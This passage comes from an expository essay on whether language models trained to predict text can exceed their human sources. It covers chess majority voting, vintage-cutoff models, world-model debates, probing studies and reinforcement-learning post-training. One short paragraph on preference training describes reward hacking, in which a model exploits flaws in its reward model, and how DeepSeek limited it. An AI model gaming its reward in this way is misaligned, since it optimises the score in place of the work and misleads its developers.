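The model's choice is, in effect, a majority vote. If five players choose between two moves and each is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 players, it is right about 98% of the time. But if all five go wrong in the same positions, the majority is right 60% of the time, no better than any one of them. And if the five are independent but each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

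*Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* makes the same argument using an experiment by Francis Galton. At a fair in 1906, 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. The essay concludes that a language model is limited by the wisdom of the crowd, not of its individual members. A commenter objected that this works only where people's mistakes are mostly random, and that nobody has shown that most of them don't come from shared bias.

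The chess results fit the voting explanation. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points in an average position, but by more than 5 in some. This pattern would be expected if the gain came from avoiding occasional blunders. The model's first choice matched Stockfish's 30% of the time, up from 23%.

Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because players rated up to 1500 vary less in their moves. Random mistakes may be all that separates a player rated 1000 from one rated 1500, but they don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. This explanation is tentative because they could measure the variety only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. They also write that their result gives no evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could devise.

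Prediction alone can produce much stronger chess than this. *CHSM8* (2026) reports a 200-game match in which a newer model, also trained without rewards or search, won 163 games against the ChessFormer limited to 1500, drew 30 and lost seven. But both players were predictors, so the match doesn't show how either compares with the people it learned from.

Voting is less useful in research because new ideas usually start out as minority opinions. In 1930 most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's claim that the continents move. A model that gave the majority view in that year's geology books would have filtered out a correct idea along with the mistakes.

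A model can also gain from authors who know different things. Suppose one player always finds the best move in the opening but picks at random from 20 moves in the endgame, while another does the reverse. If a test has equal numbers of openings and endgames, each player gets 52.5% right. A model that learns from both and always plays the likeliest move gets everything right, because in each position the expert always chooses the best move, while the other player's choices are split among 20. Zhang and colleagues prove that this is true in general for specialists of this kind.

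Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call these two effects skill denoising and skill selection, and add a third, skill generalization, in which a model has to do what none of its sources could do alone. They study all three using simulated experts who write about different parts of a network of linked facts, and find that several kinds of diversity in the data help. These experts' writing is much tidier than a scientific literature, in which authors use different terms for the same thing and contradict one another.

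### Models that stop in 1930

Researchers can test whether a predictor can surpass its authors by training one only on text written before a certain date and seeing whether it makes discoveries that people made later. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several groups now build such "vintage" models.

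The largest one as of April 2026 was talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. That is nearly as much text as GPT-3 was trained on, but talkie has 13 billion parameters, about a thirteenth as many as GPT-3. The other models are smaller. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a similar Polish project, lists one with 4 billion parameters and another with about 7 billion.

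Levine and colleagues suggest testing vintage models on inventions such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers, but they give no results for this. They did measure how surprising short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most clearly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This measures how unfamiliar the later world is to the model, but provides little evidence about whether the model could have invented any of it.

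A programming test by Levine and colleagues comes closer. They gave vintage models a few short example programs in Python, a language that dates from long after 1930, and 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved far fewer problems than similar models trained on web text, though they improved slowly with scale. All the vintage models' correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, the model was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of what it means to reverse an operation, but it is very far from inventing the computer.

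talkie's ideas about the future are not impressive either. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, it doubts that there will be a second world war and pictures 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels. But a writer in 1930 might well have said the same, so the answer may only be a good imitation of such a writer. This is the problem with dmtea's prompt again. A poor answer doesn't reveal whether the model was unable to do better or was just staying in character.

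If a vintage model produced a later discovery, the first suspicion would be that modern text had leaked into its training data. talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany, probably because of wrongly dated documents or old books with newer introductions. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Wrong answers are evidence against one only if the model can answer similar questions about earlier events, since a model that had learned no history would also get them wrong.

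A model's training data can also thin out before its nominal cutoff date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, finds that surprise starts to rise before the nominal cutoff of 1840. The court chronicles that make up most of the model's later training text end in 1820, because the chronicles of the next reign date from 1856.

Failures are hard to interpret too. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine-read scans of old books learn only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same books, and about 70% as efficiently after some automatic cleaning. They also built a modern counterpart to talkie, with the same design and computing power but trained on web pages. It did better on standard tests, though removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Much of a vintage model's apparent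 lack of insight may be due to its small size and bad scans.

General relativity is also an odd standard for this question. Everyone alive in 1911 had access to the same physics, and one person found the theory. A model would have to match the best author of its time to pass this test, and failing would only put it in the same position as every other physicist. A more informative test for the thesis question would use thousands of ordinary findings from the years just after the cutoff and check whether a model rates them above equally plausible claims that turned out false. The questions would need careful wording, because asking whether continents move gives away most of the idea.

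*InquiTree* (2026) applies a similar test to current AI agents, using research problems from 30 papers, some published before the models' cutoff dates and some after. The agents did worse on the later papers, and it concludes that they can't yet generalise reliably enough to drive discovery by themselves. Part of the gap may come from the earlier papers being in the models' training data, which would inflate those scores. Some of the cutoff dates are estimates, and the agents are not pure text predictors.

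The evidence so far is enough to reject the simplest version of this view, that a text predictor can never do better than the people it learned from. A predictor can average out their mistakes, as the chess models did. It can also combine knowledge scattered among them, though the support for this second ability comes from proofs and simulated experts. No vintage model has yet been shown to make a substantial discovery that the people it learned from had not made.

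Combining scattered knowledge could be enough for a thesis. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. The two groups of papers rarely cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment and published the idea without doing an experiment. His evidence was already in print, so a text predictor could in principle have found the idea too, but it would have had to write a conclusion that none of those papers contained.

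## The view that text cannot teach a model of the world

Some critics think text alone can't teach a system how the things it describes behave. Swanson knew what blood was when he connected fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, whereas a text predictor has processed "blood" only as a word among other words. These critics consider this a more basic problem than any gap in the written record, because even a complete library would not solve it.

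### Words and what they refer to

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. In their thought experiment, retold in *The Octopus Test for Large Language Model AIs*, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, though it has never seen anything they write about. One day it cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It handles small talk well, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't suggest anything useful because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

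A chatbot of 2026 would give a sensible answer about the bear, because people have written a great deal about bears and sticks. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because their conclusion depends on their definition of meaning. *Climbing towards NLU* defines meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate. Text contains only one side of that relation, so a system that has only text can't learn it.

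But this leaves open how well the octopus could predict. If the islanders had sent millions of messages about building things, the octopus might work out that long sticks reach further than short ones, without connecting the word "stick" to a real stick. That could be enough to write a useful reply, and perhaps a thesis.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has a more practical complaint, that language models lack stable representations of things such as who and what is in a situation, where everything is and what has just changed. One of his examples is a chatbot that can recite the rules of chess but still makes illegal moves. Experiments can test his claim because it is about what models can do.

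### Predicting a summary of what happens next

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, objects both to the data language models learn from and to what they are trained to predict. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes him as saying that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions". He wants machines to learn from video and other sensor data, as babies learn about gravity by watching things fall. TeamDay's *Yann LeCun on AMI, World Models, and Why LLMs Aren't Enough* reports his comparison that the text used to train a large language model comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes, the same as 15,000 hours of video. This comparison overstates how much information video contains, since most of those bytes repeat the previous frame, and a page of a physics textbook can contain more about gravity than an hour of footage.

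LeCun also objects that a model that has to predict every pixel of a windy street uses most of its capacity on the movement of leaves, which nobody can predict. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts only a summary of the next frame. It still learns by prediction, but not by predicting raw data. Text suffers less from this problem than video does, because writers already leave out most of that detail. AMI Labs, the company LeCun founded after leaving Meta, concedes that models that generate their predictions are "astonishingly successful for language understanding and generation", in a statement of its aims reproduced in Conffab's *AMI Labs* (2026).

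Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, with LeCun among them, describe a small version that shows how the design works. The training data are recordings of simulated robots, with each video frame paired with the action that followed it. One network, the encoder, turns a frame into a list of 192 numbers, the embedding. A second network, the predictor, takes this embedding and the action and outputs a guess at the embedding of the next frame. The encoder then processes the real next frame, and the prediction loss is the squared distance between the two:

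prediction loss = ‖predicted embedding − actual embedding‖²

With this loss alone, the encoder could give every frame the same 192 numbers, and the predictor would always be right without either network learning anything. Researchers call this collapse, and earlier versions needed various tricks to avoid it. Maes and colleagues add one term to the loss, which penalises the embeddings of many frames unless their spread along each of 1,024 random directions resembles a bell curve. Identical embeddings would form a single spike, so the penalty rules them out.

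To plan, the program encodes the current camera view and a picture of the goal as embeddings. It draws many random sequences of actions, uses the predictor to compute the final embedding each would lead to, and scores each sequence by how close that embedding is to the goal's embedding. Then it draws new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. The robot carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, and the program plans again from the new camera view.

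### LeCun's programme in 2026

Maes and colleagues' model has 15 million parameters and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. At pushing a block into position, it had an 18% higher success rate than the most similar earlier method. It planned in under a second, up to 48 times as fast as another model whose encoder had already been trained on about 124 million images. That other model did slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm, and both it and the earlier method beat Maes and colleagues' model at the easiest task, moving between two rooms.

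The embeddings contained a fair amount of information about physics, although nobody had labelled any of it. A probe, a simple program trained to read a quantity from a network's internal numbers, recovered the block's position with a correlation of 0.99 and its angle with a correlation of 0.90. The prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, while a change of colour produced a smaller rise that was not statistically significant. Maes and colleagues say that the method can plan only a short way ahead and needs recordings that cover the situations where it will be used.

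*RoboJEPA* (2026) describes a larger version, V-JEPA 2, from 2025, which learned from over a million hours of internet video and then a small amount of robot data. It could then guide a robot arm towards a goal picture without training on that task. *RoboJEPA* itself keeps the V-JEPA encoder fixed and trains the predictor on a much larger mixture of robot demonstrations. *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (NYU CDS, November 2026) reports a method, which LeCun helped develop, that adjusts a world model during planning, for instance when an object turns out to be lighter than expected.

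*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) proves, mostly with computer-checked steps, that this kind of training recovers the true hidden variables of a world, apart from a rotation or reflection, if those variables follow a bell-shaped distribution. Among the worlds it considers, no other distribution gives that guarantee. Variables that describe objects in a room rarely follow this distribution, and Maes and colleagues suspect that a mismatch of this kind caused their poor result with the two rooms.

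AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. In September, its vice-president for world models described the company as still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun is still critical of language models, and Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026) reports that he called them a dead end in July. Some developers of world models disagree with him about generating detail. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) presents a model that generates images and up to a minute of video at a time, while keeping the scene consistent in three dimensions.

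So far the JEPA results concern pushing blocks and moving robot arms. They are good evidence that a machine can learn some physics by predicting summaries, but they provide little evidence about whether another machine could learn it from text.

### Three claims about world models

People use "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and even rules for choosing actions, and points out that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. Here, a world model is an internal representation of how things are and how they change that can be used to predict unseen cases.

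Critics who say that text predictors lack a world model may mean any of three things: that predictors have no world model at all, only statistics about which words go together; that their world model is accurate in some places and wrong or missing in others; or that whatever model they have is too poor to plan with. Readers often take Bender and Koller to be making the first claim, though strictly their argument is about meaning. Marcus's complaint about unstable representations is closest to the second, and LeCun's complaint about consequences is closest to the third. People often present evidence for one of these claims as evidence for all three.

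### A board inside a list of moves

The classic experiment on whether a predictor has any world model used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and flip the discs they enclose. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small GPT model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next legal move from the moves so far. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) describes the model as having eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board.

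The researchers then trained a probe to read the contents of each square from the model's internal numbers. The probe misread 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when they used the same method on an untrained network. This showed that the information was there, but not that the model used it. So they changed the internal numbers until the probe read a different board, with one disc flipped, and checked whether the model's predictions fitted the new board. The predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors relative to the new board before the change and 0.12 after it. Changing the numbers this way worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, which the model could not have memorised.

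Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test on seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), the line-break study that Scott Alexander cites, found something similar in a full-sized commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. To predict a line break in fixed-width text, a model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word will fit. The model receives only tokens, which vary in length, and neither the character counts nor the line width are given in the text.

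Gurnee and colleagues found that the model adds up token lengths to find its place on the curve that represents the character count. Neighbouring totals lie close together, so a small miscount does little harm, and the curve's bends keep distant totals apart. The line width has a similar curve. Some of the model's attention heads, which combine information from different places in the text, rotate one curve relative to the other so that the points for the count and the width line up when the line is nearly full. The model then compares the space left with the length of the next word. When the researchers altered the count inside the model, its predictions changed accordingly. A later study of other models, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that size alone doesn't determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

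These experiments rule out the claim that text predictors learn only which tokens go together. They also test the easiest cases for a predictor, because the moves of an Othello game determine the board and the characters on a line determine its length. Ordinary writing about bears leaves most facts about bears undetermined. Models still learn some facts about the outside world from ordinary text. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reviews research that found the geographical coordinates of places inside language models, and other work in which models lost track of a changing situation.

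### Good orbits and the wrong forces

A probe can find a representation of a board inside a model that makes little use of it on other tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) therefore tested how models learn something new from a few examples. A person who understands the solar system in Newton's terms would easily learn any new quantity that depends on masses, positions and speeds. The researchers tested whether a model that predicts orbits well would too.

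They simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of coordinates, 20 billion tokens in all. A model with 109 million parameters learned to predict the planets' next positions. Its average squared error a hundred steps ahead was about a thousand times smaller than that of repeating the last known position.

Then they gave the model further training to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law is

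F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model's guesses for the rest were poor. Next they used thousands of simulated systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits the model's answers. For five different samples it found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, and not on distance at all.

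A planet's orbit hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the force on it can't be worked out from positions alone. That would have made the task impossible, so Vafa and colleagues gave the model two of the true forces from each system in the test, which left only the effect of distance to work out. A simple method that had the true masses, positions and speeds recovered Newton's law in all five samples.

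They also ran a small test on three commercial models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the positions of a planet and ten true forces, without being told that the numbers were forces, and most of the predictions were poor. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they failed to recognise that it applied.

The same method gives a mixed result for Othello. Vafa and colleagues trained a model on 20 million games and then taught it arbitrary labels that depended only on the board. If the model relied on the board, it should have given the same label to two games that reached the same position by different moves. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70, no better than an untrained network. It tended to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves, which is unsurprising, since it had only been trained to predict legal moves.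 But when it was trained to predict which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained network. The model had evidently learned a good deal about the board, but not a complete representation that it could apply to every task.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) explains much of what went wrong with the orbits. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. To the model, neighbouring intervals start out as unrelated as "cat" and "Tuesday", and even after extensive training it had learned only roughly which ones were close together. Without knowing this accurately, it can't calculate distances, let alone forces. Using fewer tokens helped. So did giving the model plain numbers instead of tokens, provided the researchers added noise in training so that it learned to recover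 from its own small errors.

The improved model still didn't find Newton's law. Given the last 100 positions, it worked out the shape of the ellipse and continued the curve, much as the astronomer Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. A probe could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² = 0.998, where 1 is perfect) but the forces less well (about 0.9). When Liu and colleagues let the model use only the last two positions, the probe could read off the forces better (0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two points don't give the model a curve to continue, so it has to calculate how the sun's pull bends the path.

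The model with the longer history also predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training on prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's, and the forces emerged only after restricting the history, which made predictions worse. This is a problem for the argument that better prediction must eventually uncover the underlying reality. Kepler's ellipses are real too, but they don't apply to a falling apple. A predictor trained on both falling apples and planets might have been more likely to find a law that covers both, but neither experiment tested that.

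Both experiments used small models trained on coordinates, so they can't establish what a large model learns from text. But they show that a model can predict very well and still have a patchy model of the world.

### What an agent's choices reveal

LeCun's claim that intelligence requires a world model has some mathematical support. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can observe a sufficiently capable agent's choices can use them to work out how its environment behaves.

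The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, in which every state is reachable from every other and the rules never change. The agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach the door, then press the switch", or a choice between two such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

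Suppose that pressing a button sometimes turns on a light, and an observer wants to know how often. The observer gives the agent 100 presses and two ways to succeed: the light comes on at most 30 times, or it comes on more than 30 times. The agent must commit to one of these with its first action, and a capable agent picks the more likely one. The observer repeats the offer with other numbers to find where the agent's choice switches. If it switches at around 40, the light comes on about 40% of the time.

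Richens and colleagues show that for a true probability P the error of such an estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When an outcome has an even chance and the agent does only half as well as possible, goals of 51 steps limit the error to 0.14, and goals of 5,001 steps limit it to 0.014. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the method worked even when the agent failed completely at some goals, as long as it did well on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of their environment, choose partly at random or are capable of fewer goals.

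No such result holds for goals that the very next step settles. An agent can be perfect at them without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. This does not imply that next-token prediction needs no world model, because a predictor has to get the probabilities themselves right, while an agent with a one-step goal only has to choose the best action. A good text predictor is therefore a model of how text continues. The theorem does not address whether it is also a model of what the text describes.

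The theorem supports LeCun's premise more than his conclusion. If a system can reach a wide range of distant goals in some environment, it has a world model of that environment, whatever its design and training, so the theorem applies to a language model as much as to a JEPA. That world model can still be badly wrong about rare events. The theorem also shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

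### Whether it is good enough to plan with

Researchers already use language models as world models, and their predictions are sometimes good enough for planning. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a program that chooses where to click on a web page by first having a language model describe what would probably happen after each possible click. It did substantially better than programs that reacted to the page without looking ahead. But its predictions became much less accurate as it looked further ahead, a problem that LeCun has made into a general argument against language models.

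A system in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) comes closer to research. It has a language model use the records of earlier AI experiments to predict how well newly proposed ones will turn out. The system then runs a few of the top-rated proposals and adds their results to the records, which improves the next round of predictions without changing the language model itself.

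The language models in both cases had probably been trained on more than text prediction, so a pure text predictor might do worse. Still, the claim that language models can't plan because their world models are too poor is too strong, since those world models can be good enough for short plans, especially when real results keep correcting them. LeCun's own designs have the same limitation, and the program of Maes and colleagues also checks the camera after every few actions.

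How much an incomplete model of the world matters for a thesis depends on how its errors can be found. In mathematics, checking the written argument can reveal them, but a chemist who plans six months of experiments from a patchy model of the reaction needs early lab results to find out which parts are wrong.

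## The view that prediction is a base to build on

The leading AI companies train a base model to predict text, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, then add other kinds of training, tools and ways of organising the work. On this view, prediction supplies knowledge and a rough ability to reason, and the additions turn these into a system that can do a job. Few people doubt that the additions help. The dispute is about whether they give a model new abilities or only bring out those it had already learned from text.

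### Why a chatbot is more than a text predictor

The journalist Kelsey Piper thinks calling today's models text predictors is misleading, because prediction is only the first stage of their training. In *When “technically true” becomes “actually misleading”*, published in The Argument, she runs GPT-2, an early and much smaller OpenAI base model, to show what that stage produces. When she typed "who was the president in 1880", it continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it continued the text with a passage about the letters of a Mrs. Taylor instead of following the request. A model trained to follow instructions attempts the poem, even though web pages rarely contain such a request followed by an answer.

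Piper also points out that current models can write deliberately unlikely text when asked, which would be odd if they could only produce the most likely next word. She concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see comes from later training. Her example can't establish this, because GPT-2 is far smaller than Claude as well as less trained, and she admits that it is a very weak predictor. GPT-3, also a base model, could do many tasks after a few examples.

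One reader objected that all language models are next-token predictors at every stage, that later training only shifts the predictions, and that almost all of a model's information is in the base model anyway. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post on levels of explanation partly answered comments like this. The reader is right about the machinery, since a trained chatbot still gives every token a probability and a program still draws one. But reinforcement learning changes what the probabilities mean. When a base model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, it is estimating how often "Paris" comes next in text of that kind. After reinforcement learning, the same 0.9 means that the model will write "Paris" nine times in ten because doing so has earned good scores, rather than because it is forecasting anybody's writing.

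### Learning from preferences

To train a model on human preferences, developers show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any response a score. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If response A scores 2 points more than response B, the chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely. This teaches a model habits that ordinary text doesn't, such as answering the question and keeping to the requested format. The method is a poor way to teach a model what is true, because people may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one.

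A model can also learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, a problem known as reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to limit this problem when training its model of the same name. The company trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, using another of its language models instead of people to compare them. It used preference scores only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

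That final stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how often a judge prefers its answers, from 62.1 to 87.6. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school math students, rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, so nearly all of its mathematical ability had come from earlier stages.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Those earlier stages used verifiable rewards, so a program checked the answers and there was no reward model to exploit. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two of them reach the right answer. Correct attempts score 1 and wrong ones 0, which makes the average reward 0.25. The training program gives each attempt a weight, which is its reward minus the average:

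correct attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75

wrong attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The program then goes through the attempts token by token, adjusting the model's parameters to make the tokens in correct attempts more likely and those in wrong ones less likely, in proportion to the weights. Suppose that four attempts began with "Factor" and four with "Guess", that the model had given each word a probability of 0.5, and that both correct attempts began with "Factor". The weights for "Factor" add up to 2 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = +1, and those for "Guess" add up to −1. With a step size of 1, far larger than anyone would use in practice, the probability of "Factor" would rise from 0.50 to about 0.56. The model would also be slightly more likely to start similar problems by factoring.

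This is a crude way to assign credit. It gives every token in a correct attempt the same weight, including wrong turns the model later corrected, and it penalizes sound steps in a failed attempt. The method works because good steps appear more often in correct attempts, so the mistakes tend to cancel out over many problems.

Here, unlike in prediction, the model learns from text it has written itself. Training can therefore favour a solution that no person has written down, which is why Silver and Sutton expect so much from learning by experience. But the model has to find that solution first. If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and so is every weight, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group. A model that solves a problem 2% of the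 time will fail all eight attempts 85% of the time, and one that solves it once in 10,000 attempts will almost never have a success to learn from.

### DeepSeek-R1 and written reasoning

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. For its first version, R1-Zero, it skipped supervised fine-tuning and went straight to reinforcement learning because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model explored. DeepSeek instructed the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The reward depended on whether the answer was right and the two parts were properly marked, not on how the model reasoned.

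The method, called group relative policy optimisation, is the one in the worked example with a few refinements. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and limited how far each update could move the model. It also divided each weight by the standard deviation of the rewards, so that a rare success counts for more. In the worked example, this division would change the weights to about +1.73 and −0.58.

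Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with about 5.3 million attempts in all. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%.

The attempts also grew much longer, eventually reaching thousands of tokens, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often. Writing out reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore give it about a thousand more rounds of computation before it answers, and it can use the intermediate results it has written down. R1-Zero could write out the kind of thinking that the physics professor's transcript leaves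 out, and training strengthened whatever kinds of thinking led to right answers.

However, the reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of more conversational reasoning. The resulting model followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. A round of reinforcement learning then raised the score to 74.0%, and later stages raised it to 79.8%.

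R1-Zero is the best-documented case of reinforcement learning applied directly to a large base model, but the base model's training data included some web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek also says that the training text included a great deal of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. This partly explains where R1-Zero's ability came from.

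### Tools, memory and teams

R1 could not use a calculator or a search engine, but a harness can give a model both, and with them exact arithmetic and facts it never learned. For research, I think the more important benefit is that the results come from outside the model. If a program fails its tests, the model has evidence that its idea was wrong, however convincing its explanation sounded.

Developers can use reinforcement learning here too, with a reward at the end of a long series of actions. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, compared models before and after this training. They put both versions in the same situations and scored the next action of each. The trained version did better in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a game about crossing a frozen lake. But when the researchers inserted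 a mistake just before that action, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After such a mistake, the trained version finished the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

So the training improved recovery from errors most, which is close to what the QAA asks of doctoral candidates when a project runs into unforeseen problems. Recovery takes time, though. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few actions, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed.

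External memory is a set of files or a database that the harness keeps outside the model. An agent can record which experiments failed and why, then read those notes in a later session. This lets it continue a project that involves more text than the model can take in at once. External memory differs from continual learning because it doesn't change the model's parameters. A false note can cause mistakes in every session that uses it.

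A harness can also run several copies of a model as a team. One might search the literature while another writes code and others look for mistakes. The team gets through more work, and a copy that didn't write an argument may spot an error that the writer missed. But copies of one model are likely to have many of the same blind spots, so a failed experiment is better evidence than another copy's opinion.

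### Counting the problems a model can solve at all

R1-Zero's jump from 15.6% to 77.9% could mean that it learned new mathematics, or that it became much more reliable at mathematics the base model could already do. To tell these apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a particular problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

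1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model that is right 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts. On a normal test, which allows one attempt, it would seem unable to solve the problem.

Training can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving any problem in a test on each attempt, while a trained version has an 80% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained version solves 48% of the test on average and the base model solves 2%. If each gets 100 attempts per problem and only one has to be right, the base model solves about 87% and the trained version 60%.

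Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. On mathematics problems, they compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

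Yue and colleagues also followed one model through training. Its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model find its good solutions more often, but with less variety, and doesn't give it new ways to reason. Distillation, which trains a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, did increase the range of problems the small model could solve. The team found similar patterns in code and in problems with pictures, but most of the models in those tests had already had instruction training, so the results are weaker evidence about pure prediction.

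### Getting more out of a base model

If training only makes good solutions more frequent, better sampling from the base model might do the same. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling. This method raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, usually 4, and rescales, so that likely answers become much more likely.

Lowering the temperature has a similar effect, but it works one token at a time, so the results can differ. Suppose one opening leads to a single answer with a probability of 0.4, and another leads to three answers with a probability of 0.2 each. Squaring token by token gives the first opening a weight of 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 0.6² = 0.36, which favours the second. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers gives the first 0.4² = 0.16 and the second 3 × 0.2² = 0.12, which favours the first, the one that leads to the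 most likely answer. Power sampling can therefore avoid an opening that is likely overall but leads only to answers that are each unlikely.

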